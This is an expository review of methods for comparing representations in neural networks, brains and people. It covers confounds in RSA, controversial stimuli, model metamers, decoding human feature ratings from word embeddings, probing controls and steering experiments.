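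### Features that vary together

Animals differ from tools in outline, texture and being alive. When such features vary together across a set of items, two systems can respond to different features and still produce the same distances between items. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine a set in which objects with similar surfaces, such as glossy balloons and light bulbs, also have similar shapes. A system that registered only gloss would match one that registered only shape. They call this a mimic effect and demonstrate it in four studies.

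They began with two functions simple enough to write down. Each item is a point on a plane, and each function implies a similarity between any two points x and y:

distance-based similarity = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

angle-based similarity = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

In one dataset, birds and bicycles cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units apart, and the lines to them from the origin meet at an angle of 76°. The distance-based and angle-based functions therefore both separate the clusters, and their similarities correlate strongly. In another dataset, dogs and airplanes cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle-based function doesn't separate them and the correlation is low. The functions are the same in both cases, but someone who tested only birds and bicycles would conclude that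 the two functions were alike.

The researchers then trained one image-recognition network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them closely tracked the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The networks trained on these copies depended entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and at about chance without it. Yet on photographs that included the pixel, their RSA scores with the ordinary network were close to those between two ordinary networks. Scores were much lower when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or when the researchers removed the pixel.

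The choice of test photographs probably raised the score. Dujmović and colleagues used 50 photographs, the five most typical of each category, because photographs within a category varied so much. Only 100 of the 1,225 pairs were of photographs from the same category, so disagreement about those pairs could lower the score only slightly.

The method also worked with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had looked at pictures in eight categories. The researchers gave networks copies of the pictures with a small white patch added, in positions that tracked the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses. Networks that classified by the patch matched monkey IT as well as an ordinary network did, even though the monkeys had seen the pictures without patches.

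One objection is that the researchers created these confounds by measuring the distances in the target system and arranging the pixels or patches to copy them. Ordinary photographs aren't made this way, and in them texture and shape may both identify a category even if the distances between textures don't resemble the distances between shapes.

Dujmović and colleagues raise this objection and try to answer it in their last study. They used the pictures from the comparison of monkeys and humans, with human IT as the target. They placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of categories, without using the brain data. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the picture and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans on one side, animals on the other, and faces close together. Across five such arrangements, networks that classified by the pixel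 matched human IT as well as an ordinary network did. Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

This answers half of the objection. A confound can produce a high score without being copied from brain data, as long as related categories have similar values on it. Many real features probably meet that condition, since cats are closer to dogs than to airplanes in colour, texture and shape. But Dujmović and colleagues still had to insert a perfectly reliable clue and train networks to depend on it, and ordinary photographs seldom contain such a clue. They call the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They concede that their results can't show whether confounds explain the scores in existing studies. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues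 that confounds are likely to exist in current datasets, and that researchers will have to manipulate images experimentally to remove them.

In the pixel experiment, a system that had only the category hierarchy scored as well on those pictures as an ordinary network, so the network's score is no evidence that it shares anything finer than that hierarchy with human IT.

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) suggests how such a confound could arise naturally. Owners may tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then separate dogs from wolves by the traces each camera leaves in the picture and still agree with people almost every time.

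Objects made to look like animals, such as a mug in the shape of a cow, separate looking like an animal from being one, two features that usually go together. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people looking at such objects. The earliest responses were very similar to responses to animals and very different from those to ordinary objects. Activity that reflected what the objects really were came later and was weaker. Feedforward networks, which pass signals in one direction only, don't have this bias toward animal appearance. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of training, and only training on animal-shaped objects produced the bias in networks.

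A network and human visual cortex can agree on what is animate when the items are ordinary animals and tools. Adding cow-shaped mugs shows that they use different features, because the network treats the mugs more like objects while visual cortex responds to them more as it would to animals. It's less clear that this is a disagreement about concepts. People know that a cow-shaped mug is not an animal, so the network is closer to their considered judgment than the first response of their own visual cortex is.

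Researchers can also vary animacy while keeping appearance nearly constant. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used visual anagrams, which are single images that look like different things depending on their orientation. They found that people's visual systems respond to animacy itself and not only to the shapes and textures that usually accompany it. A network that matched people on these images could not be relying on texture alone.

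### Easy and difficult items

Items that every system handles in the same way can't reveal differences between systems. Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tracked the decisions of many networks on ImageNet's validation photographs. Every network classified the same 46.0% of the photographs correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly, so their successes and failures matched on more than half of the set, whatever their design. Pronounced differences appeared only after Meding removed those photographs. People could predict with 81.4% accuracy which photographs would be trivial or impossible for the networks, so a researcher who picks clear examples by eye may well be picking the trivial ones.

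That result concerns classifications, but item selection has a similar effect on geometry. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating cross-modal convergence with single-stimulus, intra-modal dispersion*, returned to the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. They took four vision networks with different kinds of training, rotated their representations onto a common average as closely as possible, and measured how much the networks disagreed about each image:

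dispersion of image j = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢⱼTᵢ − cⱼ‖

Here M is the number of networks, xᵢⱼ is network i's representation of image j, Tᵢ is the rotation for network i, and cⱼ is image j's position in the common average. Low dispersion means the networks place the image in a similar position relative to the other images.

The team then compared the vision networks with language models, using the version of CKA that counts only near neighbours. For some vision networks, including DINOv2, low-dispersion images gave scores up to twice as high as random or high-dispersion images did. Dropping the quarter of images with the highest dispersion raised the score for every pairing with 12 language models, and dropping the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it. The method did not guarantee this result, because the language models were not used to select the images.

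The same pattern appears in comparisons between networks and brains. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, an earlier study from the group, sorted sentences and images by how similarly different networks represent them, and found that this predicted how well the networks would match the brain. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) summarises the study as showing that networks and brains diverge on the items that networks represent most differently from one another.

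Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that good networks and brains converge on the same representations, which would explain why agreement among vision networks predicts agreement with brains. But the images that networks agree on may be those with one obvious subject, which almost any competent system would represent in the same way. The high scores would then be real but easy to achieve. Hosseini and colleagues leave it to future work to identify what these images have in common. Under either explanation, choosing different images from the same collection can as much as double the score for the same networks, so a published score depends on the images as well as the networks.

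### Items that divide the models

If ordinary items can't separate two models, a researcher can make items that do. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte call an image controversial if two models confidently classify it in different ways. Suppose that one model is sure an image shows a 7 and not a 3, while another is sure of the reverse. People may answer 7, 3 or neither, but they can't agree with both models, so their answer must count against at least one. The controversiality of the image is

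min{p₁(7), 1 − p₁(3), p₂(3), 1 − p₂(7)}

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to each digit. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise this number.

They made 720 such images for nine models of handwritten digits and showed them to 30 people, together with 100 ordinary digits. Many of the images didn't look like any digit to people, although both models were confident in their labels. The model that best predicted people's judgments had learned what images of each digit look like, while most of the others had only learned to assign labels. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects and 60 people, a model that combined the two kinds of learning predicted people's judgments best. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

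Both winners lost their lead on the ordinary images alone. Models that only assigned labels predicted people's judgments of ordinary digits better than the winner did, and one of these models also came first on the ordinary photographs. The choice of which images to count therefore changed which model ranked as most human-like.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended the idea from labels to distances, so that it also works with RSA. They compared six networks of the same design trained on different tasks, such as recognising faces or objects. They let each network in turn stand in for the human participants and adjusted a set of computer-generated faces to maximise that network's lead over its best rival. They then asked 30 people per set to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two looked.

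On random faces, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than all the others. A set ranging from identical to very different faces produced highly consistent human judgments, and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. Researchers often choose items this way, and here it made six different networks look almost equally human. On two sets of controversial faces, the same network beat the other five. It had been trained to infer the 3D model behind a picture of a face. Its training pictures came from the same face generator as the test faces, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

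*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment of this kind. It tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Earlier work had suggested that this training makes networks more like people. The researchers searched for 1,008 images that one network confidently assigned to one category, such as lion, and another network assigned to a different one, such as race car. They produced these controversial images with an image generator trained on photographs, so that the images would contain object-like forms and not meaningless patterns. Sixty people took part, and each image was judged by ten of them, who chose between the two categories.

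| Prediction of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | 81.3% |
| The majority of nine other people | 85.0–86.8% |

None of the four networks differed significantly from chance on the images that targeted them. The result was much the same for images on which all ten people agreed.

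In the first row, two networks disagree on every image and people must choose one of the two answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one of the networks. The average over the four networks therefore has to be 50%, but the design did not force all four to score near 50%, as they did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. The experiment shows that none of the four is a good model of how people sort these images, and that none has a clear advantage over the others.

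The 17 further networks are better evidence that networks in general differ from people, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select any images. These networks agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Their agreement with people was still well above chance, so they share a good deal with people even on images designed to produce disagreement. A network's accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples did not predict how well it agreed with people.

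### Images that a network treats as the same

Controversial images test where systems draw boundaries between categories. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which differences between stimuli systems ignore. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image or sound does.

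Researchers recorded a network's activity at a chosen layer for a photograph, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. In a network that only passes signals forward, all later layers also match, so the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph. If people ignore the same things as the network, they should also recognise the new image as the same kind of object.

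Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People became less accurate at sorting the metamers into 16 categories as the layers got later, and their accuracy ended close to chance. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for speech-recognition networks, where people had to identify the metamers as words. Training networks against adversarial examples made their metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural images.

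Testing whether people can recognise a network's metamers detects differences between networks and people that ordinary similarity scores miss. Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers had no significant relationship with its Brain-Score results for any of four visual areas. RSA and linear predictivity gave similar conclusions for hearing. The vision result makes sense because a stimulus set of photographs contains no metamers. If a researcher added some, the network's distance between a photograph of a dog and its noise-like metamer would be almost zero, while a person's would be large.

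Other networks also failed to recognise most of these metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised too. So each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. A researcher who generalises from one network's failures could mistake a peculiarity of that network for something all networks lack.

Passing the test would not prove much. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that just copied its input would recognise nothing but would still pass, because its only metamers would be the original images.

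### Whether failure on synthetic items matters

A defender of shared concepts can reasonably ask why these images should count, since nobody needs to recognise a dog in what looks like static. Researchers also found the images by searching with full access to a network's activity or outputs. They can't search a person's brain that way, and people might have blind spots that such a search would reveal. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced these peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. People could still have some of their own, however.

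How much a network's failure counts depends partly on what people see in the image. Most classifiers learn to tell kinds of object apart, not to tell objects from meaningless patterns, so a confident label for noise is weak evidence about how a network distinguishes dogs from wolves. A failure is more serious when people consistently see a lion and the network labels it a race car, because both have classified the same object and disagreed.

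Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte argue that natural images are necessary but not sufficient for testing models of perception. A flexible network trained on photographs can learn to label similar photographs as people do by almost any method, and only unfamiliar images reveal which method it uses. Psychologists reason in the same way about children. A skunk that has come to look like a cat is at least as artificial as a controversial image, but children's answers about it help show whether they decide what an animal is by its appearance. Answers about ordinary skunks can't show this, because an ordinary skunk already looks like what it is.

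A failure on synthetic items doesn't invalidate a match on natural ones, but it can change the explanation for the match. The clearest example is the network that relied on a single pixel. Its high RSA score was accurate for the pictures that contained the pixel, but the score collapsed on the unaltered photographs, which showed that it had nothing to do with recognising objects. Other failures are less damaging. A network may use much the same features as people on ordinary photographs and also have sensitivities that only unusual images reveal. Reznik and colleagues accept that such partial agreement can exist alongside large disagreements about categories.

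The percentages from such tests also do not estimate overall similarity, because the researchers chose images on which the models disagree. In their experiment on faces, Golan and colleagues use accuracy on controversial items to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark. A network that agrees with people half the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network may agree with them almost always on photographs of dogs.

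For a concept such as dog, the most informative items are probably less typical than ordinary photographs but easier to recognize than synthetic noise. People can easily identify a wolf wearing a collar, a hairless dog and a dog-shaped cushion, and each of these separates what something is from what it looks like or where it usually appears.

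## Reading human feature ratings out of word and sentence embeddings

A high similarity score does not show which properties two systems agree on. Networks that recognised objects by a single pixel, ignoring the objects themselves, matched human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Researchers who study language models can instead take human ratings of words on one semantic feature, such as danger, and test whether a model's embeddings of those words predict the ratings. An embedding is the model's representation of a word or a whole sentence.

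Reading feature ratings out of embeddings seems to be a more direct test of shared concepts than comparing overall distances. Someone who has the concept of a wolf should know that wolves are dangerous, but it is hard to say how similar to dogs they should judge wolves to be. The test can also find agreement that a comparison of overall distances misses. GloVe, a program from 2014, gives each word a fixed embedding based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, found that the distances between ten animals in GloVe correlated at only 0.21 with people's similarity judgments. Yet Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) showed in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* that GloVe does contain information about how large and how dangerous animals are.

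### What people list and rate

For the McRae norms and the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) norms, people listed properties of a few hundred things, mostly concrete objects. Each property's weight is the number of people who listed it. In the McRae norms, 18 people wrote that a car has four wheels, 11 that it is expensive and 9 that it is fast.

When asked to describe a thing, people list what is distinctive about it and leave out much of what they know. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee et al., 2025) gives the example of a long neck, which people list for giraffes and swans but for little else, though most agree when asked that a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too. In that study, language models checked every listed property against every concept, which raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about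 700. Some of the added properties may be mistakes, but a property's absence from a feature list is weak evidence that people think the concept lacks it.

Ratings avoid this problem because people judge every property for every word. In 2016, Binder and colleagues published ratings, from 0 to 6, of 535 words on 65 attributes. They chose attributes that specialised systems in the brain are known to process, such as colour, pain and social interaction. "Dog" scores 5.35 for vision and 0.35 for cognition, while "love" scores 0.79 for vision and 4.52 for cognition. Two other collections cover many more words on fewer attributes. The Glasgow norms include ratings of emotional arousal, size and gender association for about 5,500 words. The Lancaster norms cover nearly 40,000 words and record how strongly people experience what each word refers to through six senses, including the sense of the body's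 interior, and through actions with five parts of the body.

### Fitting a map and drawing an axis

One way to read ratings out of embeddings is to fit a regression that predicts them, as linear predictivity does for brain responses. The regression can find a property wherever it lies in the embedding, but fitting it requires human ratings.

Projection needs no ratings. The researcher subtracts the embedding of one word from that of its opposite, for example "soft" from "hard", and treats the difference as an axis. If **h** and **s** are the embeddings of "hard" and "soft", the position of a word **w** on the axis is

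position = **w** · (**h** − **s**) / ‖**h** − **s**‖

Suppose system A in the worked example also places "soft" at (2, 1) and "hard" at (−2, −2). Subtracting "soft" from "hard" gives (−4, −3), which has length 5. The dog, at (5, 2), has a position along this direction of [5 × (−4) + 2 × (−3)] / 5 = −5.2, well towards the soft end. The last column of the table gives invented human ratings of hardness from 1 to 7.

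| Item | Place in A | Position on the soft–hard axis | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 2) | −5.2 | 2 |
| wolf | (5, 1) | −4.6 | 3 |
| cat | (5, −3) | −2.2 | 1 |
| hammer | (−5, 2) | 2.8 | 7 |
| saw | (−5, 1) | 3.4 | 6 |
| axe | (−5, −3) | 5.8 | 5 |

The axis separates animals from tools but tends to reverse the order of the items within each group. Positions on the axis correlate with the human ratings at −0.76 among the animals and −0.94 among the tools. Across all the items the correlation is 0.78, which most researchers would count as a success. Predicting each item's rating from its group's average alone would give a correlation of 0.93.

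Real studies use several pairs of opposites because the words in any one pair also differ in ways unrelated to the property. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the 2022 study, used three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". Pairing each word from one end with each from the other gives nine lines. On average, a line had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the average of the other eight for the same property, and of 0.10 with the average line for a different property. The nine lines evidently have something in common, but a cosine of 0.53 is an angle of about 58 degrees, so an axis based on a single pair of words would be a rough guide.

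### Which properties researchers can recover

The 2022 study ran 52 tests of projection in GloVe, each on one category and one property, such as animals by danger or cities by cost. Most categories had 50 words, and 25 people rated the words in each test. The median correlation between the words' positions on the axis and their ratings was 0.47. In a typical test, the axis put 65% of word pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance.

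Results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost. People's ratings were highly reliable in most tests, so disagreement among them does not explain the failures. Grand and colleagues also checked whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, explained the successes. In the 32 tests with significant results, removing the ten most extreme words lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Part of that drop is expected because people agree less about the remaining words.

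The results depend on which words define the ends of the scale. "Large" means something different for an animal than for a vehicle, so Iordan and colleagues replaced adjectives with examples from the same category. Their size axis for animals ran from words such as "rat" and "rabbit" to "elephant" and "giraffe", none of which they used as test items. With embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles about nature, this raised the correlation with people's size ratings from 0.56 to 0.93. Across all embeddings, example objects gave the best result for 18 of 24 properties and tied for best on five more. This method puts more human knowledge into the test, because the researcher has to know that elephants are large. With ten animals and ten vehicles, the individual correlations are also imprecise.

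Researchers have used regression to study which kinds of property are easiest to recover from embeddings. Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, and in a longer article in 2020, predicted the Binder ratings from embeddings learned from text alone. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, did the same with ten kinds of embedding. For each of 534 words, they fitted a map from embeddings to ratings on the other 533 and used it to predict all 65 ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over attributes, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77.

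Both found that attributes to do with thought and social life were easier to predict than most sensory ones. Space and time were particularly hard to predict. Utsumi's explanation is that people learn about abstract things mainly from text, but about weight or texture largely by handling objects. There are many exceptions, however. Chersoni and colleagues could predict taste, colour, shape, movement and loudness well, and people mention all of these often. Fast movement was easier to predict than slow movement.

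Xu, Peng and colleagues asked much newer chatbots for ratings and found a similar order. The chatbots matched human ratings best on properties such as arousal, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties, which supports the explanation that text alone omits something. The human ratings came from the public Glasgow and Lancaster norms, so they may have been in the chatbots' training data. But if the chatbots had memorised the ratings, it would be odd for them to do so much worse on movement than on arousal.

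### Words in context

BERT's embedding of a word changes with the sentence, but the Binder ratings are for single words, so Chersoni and colleagues averaged each word's embeddings across 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it. BERT did no better than the best fixed embeddings, with a correlation of 0.77 for both, and it did well and badly on much the same attributes.

Averaging removes most of what makes contextual embeddings different, so this is a weak test of them. The human raters saw an example sentence that fixed the meaning of each word, but Binder and colleagues did not release those sentences. An average over all of a word's meanings may therefore be a poor match for a rating of just one meaning.

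The team also tested whole sentences by training a simple classifier to predict whether a sentence's direct object was animate from BERT's embedding of it. The classifier was right 99% of the time, while always answering "animate" would have been right 83% of the time. The best fixed embeddings, which represent the same nouns without their sentences, reached 98%, so context could add little. A noun's animacy seldom depends on the rest of the sentence. Properties that do change with context, such as whether a particular dog is dangerous, would be a better test of what context adds.

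### A few broad dimensions behind many scales

In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on many scales, such as soft–hard and fast–slow, and found that three dimensions captured most of the variation: how good, how strong and how active a thing seems. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in language models. They used 301 words and 28 scales from a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words. For each scale, they built an axis from ten pairs of opposites.

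The tests used the embeddings a model starts with, before it takes any context into account. In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, words' positions on the axes correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The scales were also related to one another in similar ways. People who rate a thing as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and words that lie towards "soft" in the model also tend to lie towards "kind". In the middle-sized model, the correlations between scales correlated at 0.82 with those in the survey.

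A follow-up study, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), used the middle layers of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 360 words and 32 scales. The researchers put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the model's activity over the whole prompt, which in effect produces a sentence embedding. The prompts for two opposites differ only in one word, so subtracting one embedding from the other should cancel much of what the other words contribute. Correlations with people's ratings were above 0.3 for every scale and above 0.8 for the best. They were slightly higher in the model with 3 billion parameters than in the more capable one with 70 billion.

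The first three principal components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions on the 32 axes. The axes also overlapped. If all 32 had been perpendicular, three components would have explained about 9% of their variance, but they explained more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. The three-dimensional spaces for the model and the survey were closely aligned, although only the first component, from bad to good, matched well by itself. In the 2025 study, Gemma's second component reflected vividness, from "plain" to "spicy", more than strength.

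This is striking agreement about how properties go together, but it also means the 32 good correlations are far fewer than 32 independent findings. Suppose a model's kind–cruel axis carries no information except how good or bad a thing is, and correlates at 0.9 with people's ratings of goodness. If those ratings correlate at 0.8 with people's ratings of kindness, the axis will correlate with the kindness ratings at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is higher than any correlation in the 2025 study, even though the axis doesn't distinguish kindness from goodness.

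A partial correlation that controls for the good–bad ratings would detect this, since in the example it would be zero. Neither study reports one. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap shouldn't be treated as a nuisance, because it is part of what words mean to people. As evidence, they applied whitening, which gives all directions in the embeddings equal variance and removes the correlations between them. Agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. However, whitening also amplifies directions with very little variance, and noise in those directions may explain part of the drop. The argument is a reasonable defence of shared structure, but it doesn't help determine whether the model has separate concepts of kindness and goodness.

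### Controls for what the decoding shows

Researchers train a probe, which is a map or classifier, to predict a property from a model's representations. A flexible enough probe can learn to give the right answers even if the representations contain little information about the property. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same probe to predict these labels. If the probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, it is mostly memorising.

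Nobody can predict random labels for words left out of the training, so regression studies need a different version of the check. Chersoni and colleagues kept the real ratings and replaced the embeddings with random numbers. The correlation across words, averaged over attributes, fell from 0.77 to −0.01, so the fitting procedure alone could not have produced the original result. When they correlated the 65 ratings within each word, the random embeddings still reached 0.20, compared with 0.82 for the best real ones, because some attributes get high ratings for most words. A predictor that gave every word the average rating for each attribute would probably score above 0.20, which would make it a stricter baseline.

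Comparing against random embeddings does not rule out the problem in the worked example, where knowing the category was enough. A fitted map may identify which words name animals and predict typical animal ratings for all of them. Leaving out one word at a time doesn't prevent this. When Chersoni and colleagues predicted the ratings of one living thing, they had already fitted the map to the ratings of 125 others.

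Another of their results shows that the map had learned more than such broad categories. They compared each set of predicted ratings with the actual ratings of all 534 words. With BERT, the right word was the closest match 30% of the time and among the ten closest 76% of the time. Predictions that reflected only that a word named a living thing would have put the right word in the top ten about 8% of the time. Predictions that reflected smaller groups, such as birds or vegetables, would have done better, so the result does not fully separate learning properties from learning categories.

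A stricter control would compare the map with a baseline that uses only each word's category. Another would leave out a whole category, for example by fitting the map without any animals and then predicting how dangerous animals are. Neither Utsumi nor Chersoni and colleagues used either control. The design of the projection studies that tested one category at a time gives much the same protection, because knowing that every word names an animal doesn't help to rank the animals.

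| Study | What the researchers used to find the property | Control for category | Intervention on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chersoni and colleagues | Human ratings of other words | None | None |
| Grand and colleagues | Opposite adjectives or nouns | One category per test | None |
| Iordan and colleagues | Opposite adjectives, or example objects | Animals and vehicles tested separately | None |
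| Kozlowski and colleagues | Ten pairs of opposites | None | Steering of the starting embeddings |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Ten pairs of opposites | None | Steering in a middle layer |

The missing category controls could affect the conclusion that sensory properties are harder to recover. Whether a word relates to thought or social life depends largely on its category, since people and ideas score high and tools score low. Weight and temperature vary more within categories. A predictor that knows only a word's category will reach a correlation of 0.95 if 90% of an attribute's variance lies between categories, but only 0.63 if 40% does. Some of the gap between social and sensory attributes may therefore come from how the ratings vary across categories rather than from what text leaves out.

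There is a little evidence that text is not a much poorer source for concrete properties than for subjective ones. Iordan and colleagues compared animals only with animals and vehicles only with vehicles. They found an average correlation of 0.57 for concrete properties such as size, speed and furriness, and 0.52 for subjective ones such as cuteness and usefulness. The difference is small, and the tests had few items.

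### Steering a word along an axis

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model never uses. The two studies by Kozlowski and his co-authors address this by changing an embedding and checking whether the model's answers change as well. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word's representation **w** along an axis with direction **f**, which has length 1:

**w**′ = **w** + 0.33 ‖**w**‖ **f**

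For example, the researchers might push "piano" towards "beautiful" and then ask the model whether it associates a piano more with "soft" or "hard". They changed the model's activity only where "piano" occurred in the prompt, not where the model produced its answer, so they were not simply forcing it to say a particular word.

If two axes have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing a word 3 units along one also moves it 1.5 units along the other. A model that judges softness by something like a word's position on the soft–hard axis should therefore call the piano softer. The researchers found this spillover across the 32 axes, and its size and direction followed the cosine similarity between them. In the earlier study, steering the smallest Gemma model changed the probability of an answer by an average of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes.

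These experiments are the best reply to the objection that decoding shows only a correlation. The effects follow the angles between axes, which would not happen if a large push only disrupted the model in some general way. Something the model does when it answers must therefore depend on these directions.

That still leaves open how much the model normally relies on these axes. Adding a vector a third as long as the representation may put the model in a state that no ordinary sentence would produce. A better test of reliance would be to remove a word's position on an axis and check whether the model gets worse at judging the property, but neither study did this. The effects were about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the small one, even on the axis the researchers were steering. They take this to mean that large models are harder to steer, not that the properties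 are more independent in them.

Steering also does not compare the model with people. In the survey, words rated high for beauty also tended to be rated high for softness. The survey did not test whether someone who comes to find a piano more beautiful will also call it softer, which would be the human counterpart of the steering experiment.

### Consistency across tasks

People reveal much the same conceptual structure whether they list properties, rate similarity or pick which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. If a model has concepts like this, its answers to different kinds of question should also be compatible. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles, loosely defined to include a toad.

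The team used three tasks. In the first, people or models listed properties and then judged which properties applied to which items. In the second, they chose which of two words was closer in meaning to another word. In the last, they rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. The team turned each set of answers into an arrangement of the 30 items, then used a squared Procrustes correlation to measure how much of the variation in one arrangement another could explain.

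| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Properties and ratings | 84% | below 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | below 50% |

The human results are even more impressive because the property data came from Dutch-speaking Belgians in the 2000s and the rest from Americans in 2022 and 2023. GPT-3's property-based arrangement accounted for 89% of the variation in the human one, so it was closer to people's answers on the same task than to GPT-3's own similarity ratings. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on the same conceptual core in every task, while a language model may have no such core and may organise its representations differently for each prompt.

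The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the title implies. GPT-3's properties and choices agree with each other as well as the least consistent pair of human tasks does, so the incoherence comes mainly from its similarity ratings. It may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human arrangements also pool many people's answers, which removes much individual noise. Since half the items were reptiles and half were tools, a system could score quite well by consistently separating the two groups. The human arrangements showed this contrast much more clearly than any differences within the groups.

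Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's, but it made only some of them more self-consistent, and none were nearly as consistent as people. However, GPT-3 and the two FLAN models in the study are now several generations old.

Later results are more favourable, although they don't repeat the full comparison. In the 2025 study of feature norms by Suresh and colleagues, FLAN-T5 XXL judged whether each property applied to each concept, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rechecked every "true". These enriched lists and the original human lists predicted opposite similarity choices for 1,424 sets of three words. The majority choice among 31 people matched the enriched lists' prediction for 86% of these sets. The 2023 study had tested the same FLAN model, and its similarity ratings did not even separate living from nonliving things. Evidently, one way of asking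 can bring out a good deal of a model's human-like knowledge about properties when another does not.

Individual newer models also show signs of stability. Kozlowski and Boutyline got similar results from each of their four prompts, and the arrangement of objects in LLaMA3-70B changed little once the model had seen a couple of dozen examples. But in both cases the prompts asked for much the same thing, either what a word means or which word fits a description. A harder test is whether a current model that describes wolves as dangerous and dogs as tame also separates them when it judges similarity, and does so as consistently as people do.

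## Whether the match rests on the same features and is used

Suppose a copy of system A has the same activity as the original for all six items, but only the second axis affects the copy's output. The RSA and linear CKA scores between the two are both 1. Yet unlike the original, the copy cannot distinguish the dog from the hammer, because both items are at 2 on the second axis.

A high score is direct evidence only that two systems have similar distances between items. Premise 4 is the further claim that the same properties of the items produce those distances in both systems, and that each system's behaviour depends on those properties. The networks that recognised objects by a single pixel met only part of this premise, because they used the feature that produced their distances but human visual cortex responds to a different feature.

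### Dimensions behind odd-one-out choices

One way to find out which properties matter to a system is to infer them from its choices. *VICE* (2022), which introduced one method of doing this, gives the example of asking which of a suit, a flamingo and a car is the odd one out. Someone who picks the flamingo may do so because it is alive or because it is pink, and a single answer can't show which.

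Millions of answers can narrow it down. The method gives every object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity of objects i and j is then

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ

where wᵢₖ is object i's weight on dimension k. A dimension makes two objects similar only if both have some weight on it, and no other dimension can cancel its contribution. The ban on negative weights also rules out most rotations of the axes, which would leave every similarity unchanged but make the dimensions meaningless. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) labels the 66 human dimensions with terms such as "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "tubular".

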